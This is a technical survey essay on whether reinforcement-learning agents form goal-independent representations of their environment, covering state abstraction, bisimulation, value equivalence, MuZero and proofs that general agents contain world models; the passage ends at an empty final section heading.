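# Whether Learned AI Agents Have Task-Independent Shared Representations of Their Environment

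## What the question asks

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by acting in an environment and receiving a numerical reward for the results. The environment may be a video game, a simulated kitchen or a warehouse floor. During training, the neural network that controls the agent develops patterns of internal activity that track the agent's surroundings, such as one pattern for an open door and another for a shut one. Each pattern is the agent's representation of the thing it tracks. How far these representations depend on the agent's goal is an open question. An agent that fetches keys and an agent that fetches fruit may encode the same room differently. A single agent that fetches both may also encode the room differently depending on which it is looking for.

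### States, rewards and goals

Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual formal setting, the Markov decision process. A state $s$ is the complete situation of the environment at one moment, and an action $a$ is one of the things the agent can do in it. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the score for that step. The agent's policy, $\pi$, assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

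$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. A value function gives the agent's expected return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return from $s$ if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

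Value-based methods such as the deep Q-network (DQN), introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), train a network to estimate $Q$ and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the expected return. PPO also clips its objective to remove the incentive for large changes to the policy. Neither DQN nor PPO trains the network to predict the next state, so any accurate picture the agent forms of how its environment works is a by-product.

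Some agents receive their goal as an input. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy of such a goal-conditioned agent as $\pi(a \mid h, g)$, where $h$ is the history of the agent's observations and actions and $g$ is the task. The reward also depends on the task, but the transition function does not. For example, a locked door stays locked whether or not the agent's task is to enter the room behind it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define an environment as states, actions and a transition function, without a reward. They specify goals separately, for instance as reaching one state or reaching several states in order.

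One reason to expect an agent's representation to survive a change of goal is that the environment stays the same. A reason to doubt it is that the agent is rewarded only for its actions. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, for which the positions and speeds of other vehicles matter but the colour of the buildings does not. Nothing in the car's reward favours encoding that colour, though an agent whose job was to find the yellow house would need it.

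### World models and state representations

The phrase "world model" causes a good deal of trouble here. Zhu notes that researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and predictors of the next state alike, and settles on a broad definition: a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Richens and colleagues use a narrower one. For them a world model is an approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition function with bounded error,

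$$|\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) - P(s' \mid s, a)| \le \epsilon,$$

and they set it apart from an encoding of the environment's present state alone, which is a state representation.

A robot arm is next to a table with a key on it. If an observer can read from the robot's internal activity that the key is near the table's edge, the robot has a state representation. It has a world model only if it also carries information about what happens next. If a push sends the key to the floor with probability 0.30 and the robot approximates that probability as 0.35, the error on that transition is 0.05. If no other transition has a larger error, the robot has a world model with $\epsilon = 0.05$.

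The narrow definition is more useful for a question about sharing. Under the broad one, two robots could count as sharing a world model just because both encoded the key's location, even if they made completely different predictions about what touching it would do. But even under the narrow definition, two robots could assign the same probability to every transition and still use entirely different patterns of activity to represent "key near the edge". A proof that agents must have accurate world models therefore does not show how similar their representations are.

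### Across goals and between agents

The word "shared" covers two claims. One is that a single agent shares a representation of its environment across several goals. To test this, a researcher keeps the network fixed, changes only the goal input, and compares the network's internal activity in the same state under each goal. Because the network is the same, the researcher can compare the activity unit by unit.

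The other claim is about agents trained separately, perhaps with different goals. Comparing their networks unit by unit means very little, because unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other. Researchers have to allow some transformation between the two networks' representations before calling them the same, and the answer can depend on how flexible that transformation is.

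Neither claim implies the other. Two agents might each use a single encoding for all their goals, but not the same one. Or their encodings might match closely under every goal, even though both agents re-encode the room each time the goal changes.

### Content and ordering

"The same representation" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the same facts about the environment can be recovered from the representation whatever the goal (task-independent content), or that the representation ranks the same objects as alike and the same features as prominent whatever the goal (task-independent ordering). A small example shows how a representation can have one without the other.

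A room contains a red key, a blue key, a red apple and a blue apple. Let colour be 0 for red and 1 for blue, and let shape be 0 for a key and 1 for an apple. An agent represents each object as a pair of numbers, its colour times a colour weight and its shape times a shape weight. The distance between two objects is the weighted difference in colour plus the weighted difference in shape.

This way of measuring likeness has a history in cognitive science. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces*, develop a theory by Peter Gärdenfors in which concepts are regions of a geometric space. Distance in that space is a weighted sum over domains such as colour and shape, and the weights "depend on the current context". (They also require the weights to add up to the number of domains, which multiplies every distance below by the same factor and changes no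 ranking.)

An agent that fetches keys has little use for colour, so it could have a colour weight of 0.1 and a shape weight of 1. An agent that fetches red things would have the reverse weights.

| Pair | Distance when fetching keys | Distance when fetching red things |
|---|---|---|
| Red key and blue key | 0.1 | 1 |
| Red key and red apple | 1 | 0.1 |
| Red key and blue apple | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The key-fetcher represents the red key as most similar to the blue key, while the red-fetcher represents it as most similar to the red apple. Shape accounts for most of the variation in the key-fetcher's representation, and colour for most of it in the red-fetcher's.

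Both agents' representations still contain all the facts, however. The key-fetcher represents the blue apple as (0.1, 1) and the red-fetcher represents it as (1, 0.1). Dividing each number by its weight gives (1, 1), meaning blue and apple, in both cases. The same works for the other three objects, so the representations share content but not ordering. The arithmetic is the same for a single goal-conditioned agent told first to fetch keys and then to fetch red things.

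A feature vanishes only when its weight is exactly zero. If the key-fetcher's colour weight dropped to 0, the red key and the blue key would both sit at (0, 0), and no later calculation could tell them apart. But real activity is noisy, so a small weight can also make a feature hard to read, as when the colour signal is 0.1 and the numbers vary by about 0.1 from one moment to the next.

"Recoverable" also leaves open what does the recovering. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this precise with a quantity they take from earlier work, usable information. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for example all linear ones. The usable information that a representation $Z$ carries about a variable $Y$ is the amount by which access to $Z$ lowers the smallest prediction error the family can reach. Let $L_0$ be that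 smallest error, measured as cross-entropy, when the predictor has to guess $Y$ blind, and let $L_Z$ be the smallest error when it sees $Z$. Then

$$\text{usable information} = L_0 - L_Z.$$

With four equally common objects and no noise, a linear predictor can recover the full one bit each about colour and shape from either agent. Another representation might contain the same bit about colour but encode it so intricately that a linear predictor could recover almost none of it. Claims about content are therefore always relative to some family of predictors.

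Much the same is true of claims that two representations are alike. As Almudévar and Ortega point out, a comparison that permits any invertible linear map ignores stretching, so it would treat the key-fetcher and the red-fetcher as identical. A comparison that permits only rotations would distinguish them. Even measures based directly on distances can disagree. The four objects form six pairs, and correlating the six distances across the two agents gives about −0.34. Correlating the ranks of those distances gives +0.5, because both agents place the objects that differ in both respects farthest apart.

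Trained networks show the pattern too, though less clearly. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers, not agents, on pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. Each network learned to report one of these features. They then froze the network and fitted a linear readout for all three. The features a network didn't need were harder to read than in an untrained network, but still readable above chance. The networks differed much more in which pictures they represented as similar. By this measure, networks trained on one feature resembled untrained networks more than networks trained on another. The content was only partly shared, because training had weakened the unused features, and its ordering was very different.

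Conversely, two networks can have nearly the same ordering while one holds a fact that the other lacks, and this case is more misleading. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) in which a network learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. It reported both perfectly on new data. But in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one about 5%. The network looked very similar to networks that computed only the simple feature and very different from networks that computed only the complicated one.

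The geometry of a representation has some bearing on its content. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that several standard similarity measures amount to the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two networks, taken over a distribution of variables one might want to read out. Because this is an average, two networks can score high and still disagree on the one variable that someone cares about.

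### What a common prior may consist of

If two separately trained agents have similar representations, the cause may be the environment or a common prior, which is any structure the agents shared before they learned the task. This structure may come from the architecture of their networks, from inherited biases such as starting weights copied from one ancestor, or from earlier training data, as when both agents are built from the same language model. It may also be a convention, like passing on the right, which works because everyone already follows it.

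Architecture alone can make some features easier to read from a network than others. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, colour was the easiest feature to read from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture, and this order held in two different architectures. When they trained networks on pictures where colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was easier to read than shape. When shape and texture were equally predictive, shape was easier to read. Someone who compared only the trained networks would see independent learners converging on colour and might attribute this to the task, even though colour and shape were equally useful for it.

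Agreement between agents is therefore stronger evidence about the environment when the agents had less in common beforehand. Agents always have some prior in common, but how much varies. Two neural networks that learn by gradient descent from the same pixels, for example, already share a great deal.

### Why the answer matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out what information the network encodes and how it uses that information. They usually observe an agent under a particular goal or set of goals, and the value of their descriptions depends on whether those descriptions still hold when the goal changes.

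A description can fail even when the content is intact, as in the example of the four objects. Suppose a researcher fits a probe, a simple model that reads a stated variable from internal activity, to recover colour while the agent fetches red things. The colour signal is 0 for red objects and 1 for blue ones, so the researcher naturally sets the cut-off at 0.5. When the agent switches to fetching keys, blue objects produce a signal of only 0.1, and the probe classifies all four objects as red. A cut-off of 0.05 would have worked under both goals, but the researcher had seen only the first and had no reason to choose it.

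Richens and colleagues note a related weakness, that researchers fit each probe to a particular agent and environment and may have to retrain it if either changes. Giving an agent a new goal is a smaller change than replacing its network, since the weights stay the same. Experiments have to determine case by case whether an old probe still works with the new goal.

Reasoning from absence is even riskier. A researcher who finds no trace of colour while the agent fetches keys might conclude that the agent cannot tell red from blue. That conclusion is false if the agent's colour weight is zero under that goal and 1 under another, and the error will go unnoticed until someone asks the agent for something red.

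## What a single goal lets an agent leave out

An agent that only fetches keys loses no reward by treating red keys and blue keys as identical. Researchers who study state abstraction have worked out which distinctions an agent with one goal can ignore. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that assigns every state to a group, and the agent treats all states in a group as one. If the key-fetcher's $\phi$ ignores colour, "red key on the table" and "blue key on the table" become a single state.

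### What merged states must have in common

The standard classification comes from Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman's *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates its five criteria and main theorems. An MDP is a Markov decision process. Each criterion specifies what states must share before an agent may merge them, and the table below lists the criteria from strict to loose. $Q^*$ is the $Q^\pi$ of an optimal policy. Planning here means computing a policy from a model of the merged states. Q-learning, which DQN builds on, estimates $Q^*$ from experience.

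| Merged states share | Does planning find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Yes | Yes |
| $Q^\pi$ for every action and every policy | Yes | Yes |
| $Q^*$ for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| The best action alone | Not always | Not always |

An agent can need more information to find the best policy than to follow it, so sharing a best action isn't enough reason to merge two states. Suppose a robot stands at a junction. The left corridor ends at a dock with a reward of 10, and the right corridor ends at a dock with a reward of 1. Turning right also earns a reward of 0.5 on the way. At the end of either corridor, the best action is to dock. If the robot merges the two corridor ends, both turns seem to lead to the same place, so it turns right for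 the extra 0.5 and collects 1.5 in total instead of 10. The merged description would still be enough for the robot to follow the best policy, which is to turn left and then dock.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the looser criteria with a grid world whose state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can raise the colour by one, for a penalty that grows with the colour's current value, or raise the counter by one, for a fixed penalty. Neither action ever helps. The agent needs only X and Y to preserve the best action and its value. It also needs the colour to preserve $Q^*$ for every action, because the colour determines the penalty for raising it. If colour and counter can each take 100 values, the full description has 10,000 states for each position. Dropping the counter leaves 100, and dropping the colour as well leaves one. In their map, X alone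 determines the best action, but planning with X alone produces a poor policy.

The strictest criterion has a name of its own, bisimulation. As Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, define it, two states $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$ of bisimilar states,

$$R(s,a) = R(t,a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid t,a).$$

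In words, the same action earns the same reward in both states and has the same chance of leading to each group.

Bisimulation depends on the goal because its definition includes the reward. If every reward in an environment is zero, a single group containing every state meets both conditions, since the rewards are all equal and every action leads back into the group with probability 1. In the grid world, the agent's own action changes the counter, but the counter never affects a reward, so states that differ only in the counter are bisimilar. Even the strictest criterion therefore preserves only the part of the transition function that matters for the goal.

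Bisimilar states have equal values only under policies that don't themselves react to the irrelevant features, as *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) explains. For a self-driving car, two streets with the same traffic may be bisimilar even if only one has a yellow house, but a policy that brakes whenever it sees a yellow house has a different value on each.

### Merging mirror images

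Bisimulation compares the same action in two states, so it does not match states that differ only in having left and right swapped. MDP homomorphisms can match them because they relabel actions as well as merge states. In *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Ravindran (2004) developed a framework based on these homomorphisms to account for "the ability to selectively ignore irrelevant details".

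Halvagal and colleagues use a two-by-two grid in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching the upper right square. It can move up, right, down or left. If it stays where it is when it bumps into a wall, its moves from the two squares next to the goal have the following results.

| Square | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower right | Goal | Stays | Stays | Lower left |
| Upper left | Stays | Goal | Lower left | Stays |

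The squares are not bisimilar, because moving up earns the reward from one and nothing from the other. But if "up" changes places with "right" and "down" with "left", the top row of the table turns into the bottom row. This relabelling goes with a reflection $\sigma$ of the grid along the diagonal from the lower left square to the goal, and it leaves every transition and reward as it was:

$$P(\sigma(s') \mid \sigma(s), \sigma(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(\sigma(s), \sigma(a)) = R(s, a).$$

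The agent can therefore merge the lower right and upper left squares and solve a problem with three states instead of four. The original grid has 16 combinations of state and action, and the reflection groups them into eight pairs.

The reflection saves a working agent from computing the same values separately for the two squares. The part of the agent that selects actions must still tell the squares apart, though, because moving to the goal means going up from one and right from the other.

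Moving the reward changes which squares can merge. If the upper left square becomes the goal, it can no longer merge with the lower right one. Reflection across the other diagonal now merges the lower left square with the upper right. An agent that used one fixed description for both goals would have to keep all four squares separate. Walsh and colleagues take the same precaution in their method for transferring abstractions to new tasks, which keeps any feature that at least one earlier task needed.

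### Different models with the same values

An agent can also distinguish all its states but be wrong about how they connect, as long as the mistakes don't affect the values. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give the example of a deterministic maze with a single goal, where a square $d$ steps from the goal has the optimal value $\gamma^d$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, every square three steps away has the value 0.729. Suppose an agent four steps away can move left or up, to two different squares that are each three steps from the goal. Both moves are worth $0.9 \times 0.729 \approx 0.656$. A model with the two destinations swapped would give the same values, so we can't tell from the values which square "left" leads to.

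Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of ambiguity into a definition. For them a model is a reward function together with a transition function. To evaluate a policy, an agent can start with any function $v$ that gives each state a number and repeatedly apply the policy's Bellman operator, which replaces the number at each state with the expected reward for one step plus the discounted number at the next state:

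$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right].$$

Here $A$ is the action the policy picks and $S'$ is the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. The two models are then interchangeable for an agent that uses only those policies and functions.

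The larger the sets, the fewer models remain equivalent to the true one. For known rewards, $m$ linearly independent policies and $k$ linearly independent functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent transition functions has at most

$$|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$$

dimensions, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The two-by-two grid has 16 combinations of state and action with three free probabilities each, so 48 dimensions to begin with. With four independent policies, which is the most that four actions allow, the bound is 48 for one function, 32 for two, 16 for three and 0 for four. So a single function guarantees no narrowing at all, and four leave only the true transitions.

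Those functions can be anything, however, whereas an agent with one goal cares about the value functions that belong to its own reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require only that a model give the right value function for each policy considered. Many models usually pass this test even when it covers every policy, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is optimal in the real environment too. If the colour of the buildings makes no difference to the value of any policy considered, the self-driving car's model can have every house turn purple at the next junction and the car will drive just as well. (The policy that brakes for yellow houses breaks this condition, for the reason given earlier.)

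How much a single goal lets an agent leave out depends on the environment. In the maze, the ambiguity arises only because some squares have equal values. If every square had a different value, an observer could compare the value of a move with the values of the squares and work out where the move leads. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single generic reward function is enough for this in a finite deterministic environment, and that training on sufficiently varied goals can also remove the ambiguity in other environments. A single goal is less informative when moves have random outcomes, because a move that always leads to a square worth 0.5 has the same value as one that leads with equal probability to squares worth 0 and 1.

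### MuZero's learned model

MuZero, a planning agent that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, let researchers test these ideas on trained networks. It encodes the current situation as an internal state and predicts, for any action, the next internal state and the reward. It also predicts a value and a policy from each internal state. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with targets from actual play and from MuZero's own search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training loss includes no target for the transitions themselves. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, minimizing MuZero's loss also minimizes an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence, so one might expect MuZero's model to get the values right and little else.

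MuZero's learned model didn't reliably predict values either. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 agents trained on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Each agent's model predicted the total reward over the next few steps of the agent's own policy. Predictions for the nearest steps were almost exact, but the error grew as the horizon approached the five or ten steps the model was trained to predict. The paper also tested the models' predictions for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two tasks. The models predicted reward less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

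The same weakness appeared during training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model saved early misjudged the better policies the same agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, which He and colleagues suggest may be because those predictions covered only five steps.

Errors of this kind limit what an agent can discover by planning. When MuZero searches through possible futures, it normally favours the actions that its learned policy rates highly. He and colleagues changed the search to give every action equal preference. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but far worse than the same search with the true model. The learned policy had been steering the search towards action sequences whose outcomes the model could predict.

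These experiments cover one algorithm in three simple environments, and He and colleagues warn against extending the results to agents with additional training losses. The researchers measured mistakes about reward, and a value-equivalent model would have made none. A better policy for the same goal depended on the facts that the model had wrong, so the goal did not allow MuZero to leave them out. A more likely cause of the mistakes is that the actions involved were rare in the model's training data. If so, two agents with the same goal could have models that fail in different places because the agents explored differently.

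### Whether the goal creates the states

The approaches so far start from a full set of states and use the goal to determine which of them to merge. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that an animal or a person instead begins without a complete list of states, and that the goal produces one. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent where the crossing is and what the signal shows, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to represent what types of vehicles are approaching and whether they are free. Amir and colleagues take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we class various objects as cups because they serve the same purpose, not because the objects themselves are alike.

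In their formal version, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal ranks probability distributions over experiences by how desirable they are. All the distributions that rank equally make up one "telic state", from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) writes the set of telic states for a goal $g$ as

$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H}) / \sim_g,$$

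where $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ is the set of all distributions over experiences and $\sim_g$ means "equally desirable under $g$". Amir and colleagues' example is a walk to the park by any of six routes. For a walker who only wants to get there, all six belong to one telic state. If the walker also wants coffee, the routes that pass the café form one telic state and the rest another.

They cite supporting findings from neuroscience, such as the finding that grid cells adapt to an animal's current goal. Researchers once thought these cells encoded the animal's position in fixed coordinates. They also predict that brain areas thought to encode states or values separately may encode both jointly, though they call their neural predictions speculative. They report no tests on trained networks.

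I think the mathematics supports a weaker claim than the philosophy.

To sort the routes by whether they pass the café, the walker must already know which ones do. Amir and colleagues assume this knowledge: the agent keeps a fixed model of its environment, and only its policy determines which experiences are likely. When the walker decides to get coffee, one telic state splits into two, but the model of the streets stays the same. They make this assumption for simplicity. A version in which goals also shaped the environment model would challenge shared representations more seriously, but they have not yet worked one out.

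A telic state also differs in kind from the representations that interpretability researchers look for, because it groups whole courses of experience, whereas a pattern of activity for "key near the edge" encodes a single moment. Amir and colleagues expect two hand movements towards the same button to remain distinct at the sensorimotor level and to converge only at more conceptual levels. If so, the ordering would change but much of the content would stay intact.

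### Why an agent may keep what it could drop

The theorems about abstraction and value equivalence establish what information is enough for good performance, but not that training removes the rest. For example, a car that encodes the colour of every building but never uses it earns the same reward as one that doesn't encode it.

Limited capacity gives an agent some reason to leave out information its goal doesn't require. A small network that uses its capacity to represent buildings has less left for traffic. Grimm and colleagues found in 2020 that value-equivalent models can outperform models trained to predict transitions when both have the same limited capacity. The reason to leave things out should be weaker for a network with more capacity than it needs.

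An agent also can't merge states that share $Q^*$ until it knows $Q^*$, and Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that finding such an abstraction means solving the original task first. A network that learns from pixels starts with input that distinguishes red from blue, and it has to learn a good deal about the task before it can safely discard the difference. By then it may have little to gain from discarding it. Hermann and Lampinen's results are consistent with this, since their image classifiers weakened the features they didn't need but didn't erase them.

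Exact merging is rare outside toy problems. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) observe in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that it doesn't help in environments where no two states are exactly alike. They instead study merging states that are nearly alike, with a bounded loss in performance. A trained network may be looser still, placing two states close together without making them identical, so that a sufficiently sensitive probe could still tell them apart.

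The goal alone also does not determine which states an agent represents as similar. In a larger maze with the same kind of mirror symmetry, Halvagal and colleagues found that DQN and PPO both learned to solve the same task, but DQN represented equivalent states as similar while PPO mostly grouped states by their best action.

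## Proofs that an agent with many goals contains one model

An agent with a single goal can ignore many facts about its environment, but the more goals it has to be ready for, the fewer facts it can ignore. Several theorems formalize this by showing that if an agent does well enough on a suitable variety of goals, an observer can work out the environment's transition function from the agent's choices or values.

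### What a policy reveals

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published an early result of this kind, the good regulator theorem, in 1970. It proves that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as itself the model. The theorem is often said to prove that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system, but Richens and colleagues point out that the actual result is much weaker.

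Under the theorem, even a constant policy qualifies as a model. Suppose a machine has a reset button that returns it to the same state from any other. A regulator that presses this button at every step makes the machine perfectly predictable, and its policy is deterministic, so it qualifies as a model of the machine. But the regulator would behave the same way however many states the machine had, and nobody could learn from its policy what the other buttons do.

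*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much a policy does reveal. Imagine an observer who knows which states and actions exist but considers every possible transition function equally likely. The observer then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for some known reward. There are $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies, and as long as the reward is not the same in every state, each of them is the unique best policy in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning the policy therefore narrows the possibilities to one share, which is worth

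$$\log_2 |A|^{|S|} = |S| \log_2 |A| \text{ bits}.$$

For the two-by-two grid, with four states and four actions, that comes to 8 bits. This is very little, because the grid has 48 free probabilities and each would take infinitely many bits to write out exactly.

If every state satisfies a goal, every policy achieves it, so an observer learns nothing about the transition probabilities from seeing which policy the agent follows. Adding more goals like this doesn't help. To learn more, the observer needs goals for which the best action depends on the transition probabilities in many different ways.

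### Goals that make an agent bet

Richens and colleagues designed such goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and some route from every state to every other. The agent sees the complete state and follows a deterministic policy, which can depend on its goal and on everything that has happened so far.

A basic goal specifies a set of states or actions and whether the agent must reach them now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal lists several basic goals in order, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the list. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot picks the more promising option.

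The agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If $\delta$ is 0.25 and the best possible robot would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this robot must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

To see how the proof works, suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with a probability $P$ that the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the robot to pull the lever ten times, returning to it after each attempt. With its first action, the robot bets that the hatch will open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and it succeeds if the bet is right. If $P$ is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

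| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 |

An optimal robot switches bets between $r = 2$ and $r = 3$. It would switch there only if $P$ were between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the observer can narrow $P$ to this range by watching the robot's first action for each $r$. More pulls make the range narrower. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can recover the whole transition function without looking inside the robot.

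A robot with a higher failure rate may switch a little too early or too late, which widens the range. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered model is at most

$$\left|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ on the right is short for the true probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound is about 0.10 at depth 50 and 0.05 at depth 201. Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent ($\delta = 0.9$) still has to carry a model accurate to 0.10 if it keeps up that rate at depth 501.

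The bound is much less informative for rare events. Suppose the lever jams once in a thousand pulls. At depth 201, the model recovered from even an optimal agent could be wrong about that probability by about 0.003, so it could leave out jamming altogether. The theorem therefore guarantees that agents agree about common transitions at much lower depths than it does for rare ones.

The proof also requires the agent to be competent at a very large number of goals, though not every possible goal. Letcher and colleagues count $n|S|^2|A|$ of them, which is 100,000 for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and a goal depth of 50.

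### Why immediate goals are not enough

If every goal must be achieved at the next step, the agent's choices place no useful limit on any transition probability. Richens and colleagues prove this for an agent that chooses optimally for all such goals. Suppose two buttons might open a door, and the agent always presses the left one. This is optimal if the left button works with probability 0.9 and the right one with 0.1. It is also optimal if both always work, or if neither ever does. The agent's choice shows that the left button is at least as likely to work as the right, but the probability for either could still be anything from 0 to 1.

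Longer goals avoid this problem because they make the agent compare an unknown probability with a known count. For example, the agent might have to decide whether to bet on "more than two openings in ten", and the observer can raise or lower that count until the agent's choice changes.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's worst-case guarantee didn't apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average. Their average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ here is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. This is encouraging for the method, since no real agent is likely to meet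 the worst-case condition. However, a model with a low average error can still have large errors on particular transitions.

An agent can also be competent at many goals without knowing what causes what within a single moment. Suppose the state of a kitchen includes whether there is smoke and whether the alarm is ringing. The transition function gives the probability that both will be present at the next step, and an agent can plan for any goal with that information. But the same probabilities could arise if smoke set off the alarm or if the alarm somehow produced smoke. Two agents could therefore agree on every transition probability and still disagree about whether disconnecting the alarm would prevent the smoke. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting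 to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent is deterministic. A model is harder to infer from the choices of an agent that picks between bets at random, and the proof fails if $\delta$ is 0.5 or more. A robot that flips a fair coin to choose between "at most $r$" and "more than $r$" wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best bet would win. It therefore meets the standard for every $r$ without knowing anything about the lever.

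Below 0.5, the agent has to lean towards the better bet whenever one is clearly better, and the observer can find the point where it starts to lean the other way. With $n$ pulls, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and 50 pulls, this gives 0.11 at $\delta = 0$, 0.18 at $\delta = 0.4$ and 0.27 at $\delta = 0.49$. Randomness lets an agent get by with less knowledge of the environment, but a capable agent must still learn something about it.

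The other assumption is that the agent can see the complete state. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without this assumption, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Surprisingly, this means an agent can have a model of its environment without ever knowing where it is.

The goals have no deadline and no penalty for being slow, so wandering at random works as well as any other strategy. A robot that wanders will eventually reach the lever and pull it as many times as the goal requires. As Cifuentes remarks, such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. The robot needs knowledge only for its opening bet, which requires knowing how often the hatch opens.

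The result requires goals that refer to the true states. If goals refer only to what the agent observes and all states look alike, the best policy is the same whatever the transition probabilities are, so an observer can't recover anything about those probabilities from the policy. Cifuentes also notes that adding a cost for delay might make the theorem false. A household robot's instructions are usually about things it can perceive and are usually meant to be carried out fairly promptly, so it is unclear how far the extension applies to such a robot.

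Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. The observer can compare one run of successes with one run of failures, instead of combining every sequence with at most $r$ openings. For $P = 0.3$, an optimal robot would rather bet on three failed pulls in a row (0.34) than on one success (0.30), but would choose one success over four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices show that $P$ is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For deterministic, near-optimal agents, the worst-case error from such bets shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the original bound.

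### Recovering a model from values

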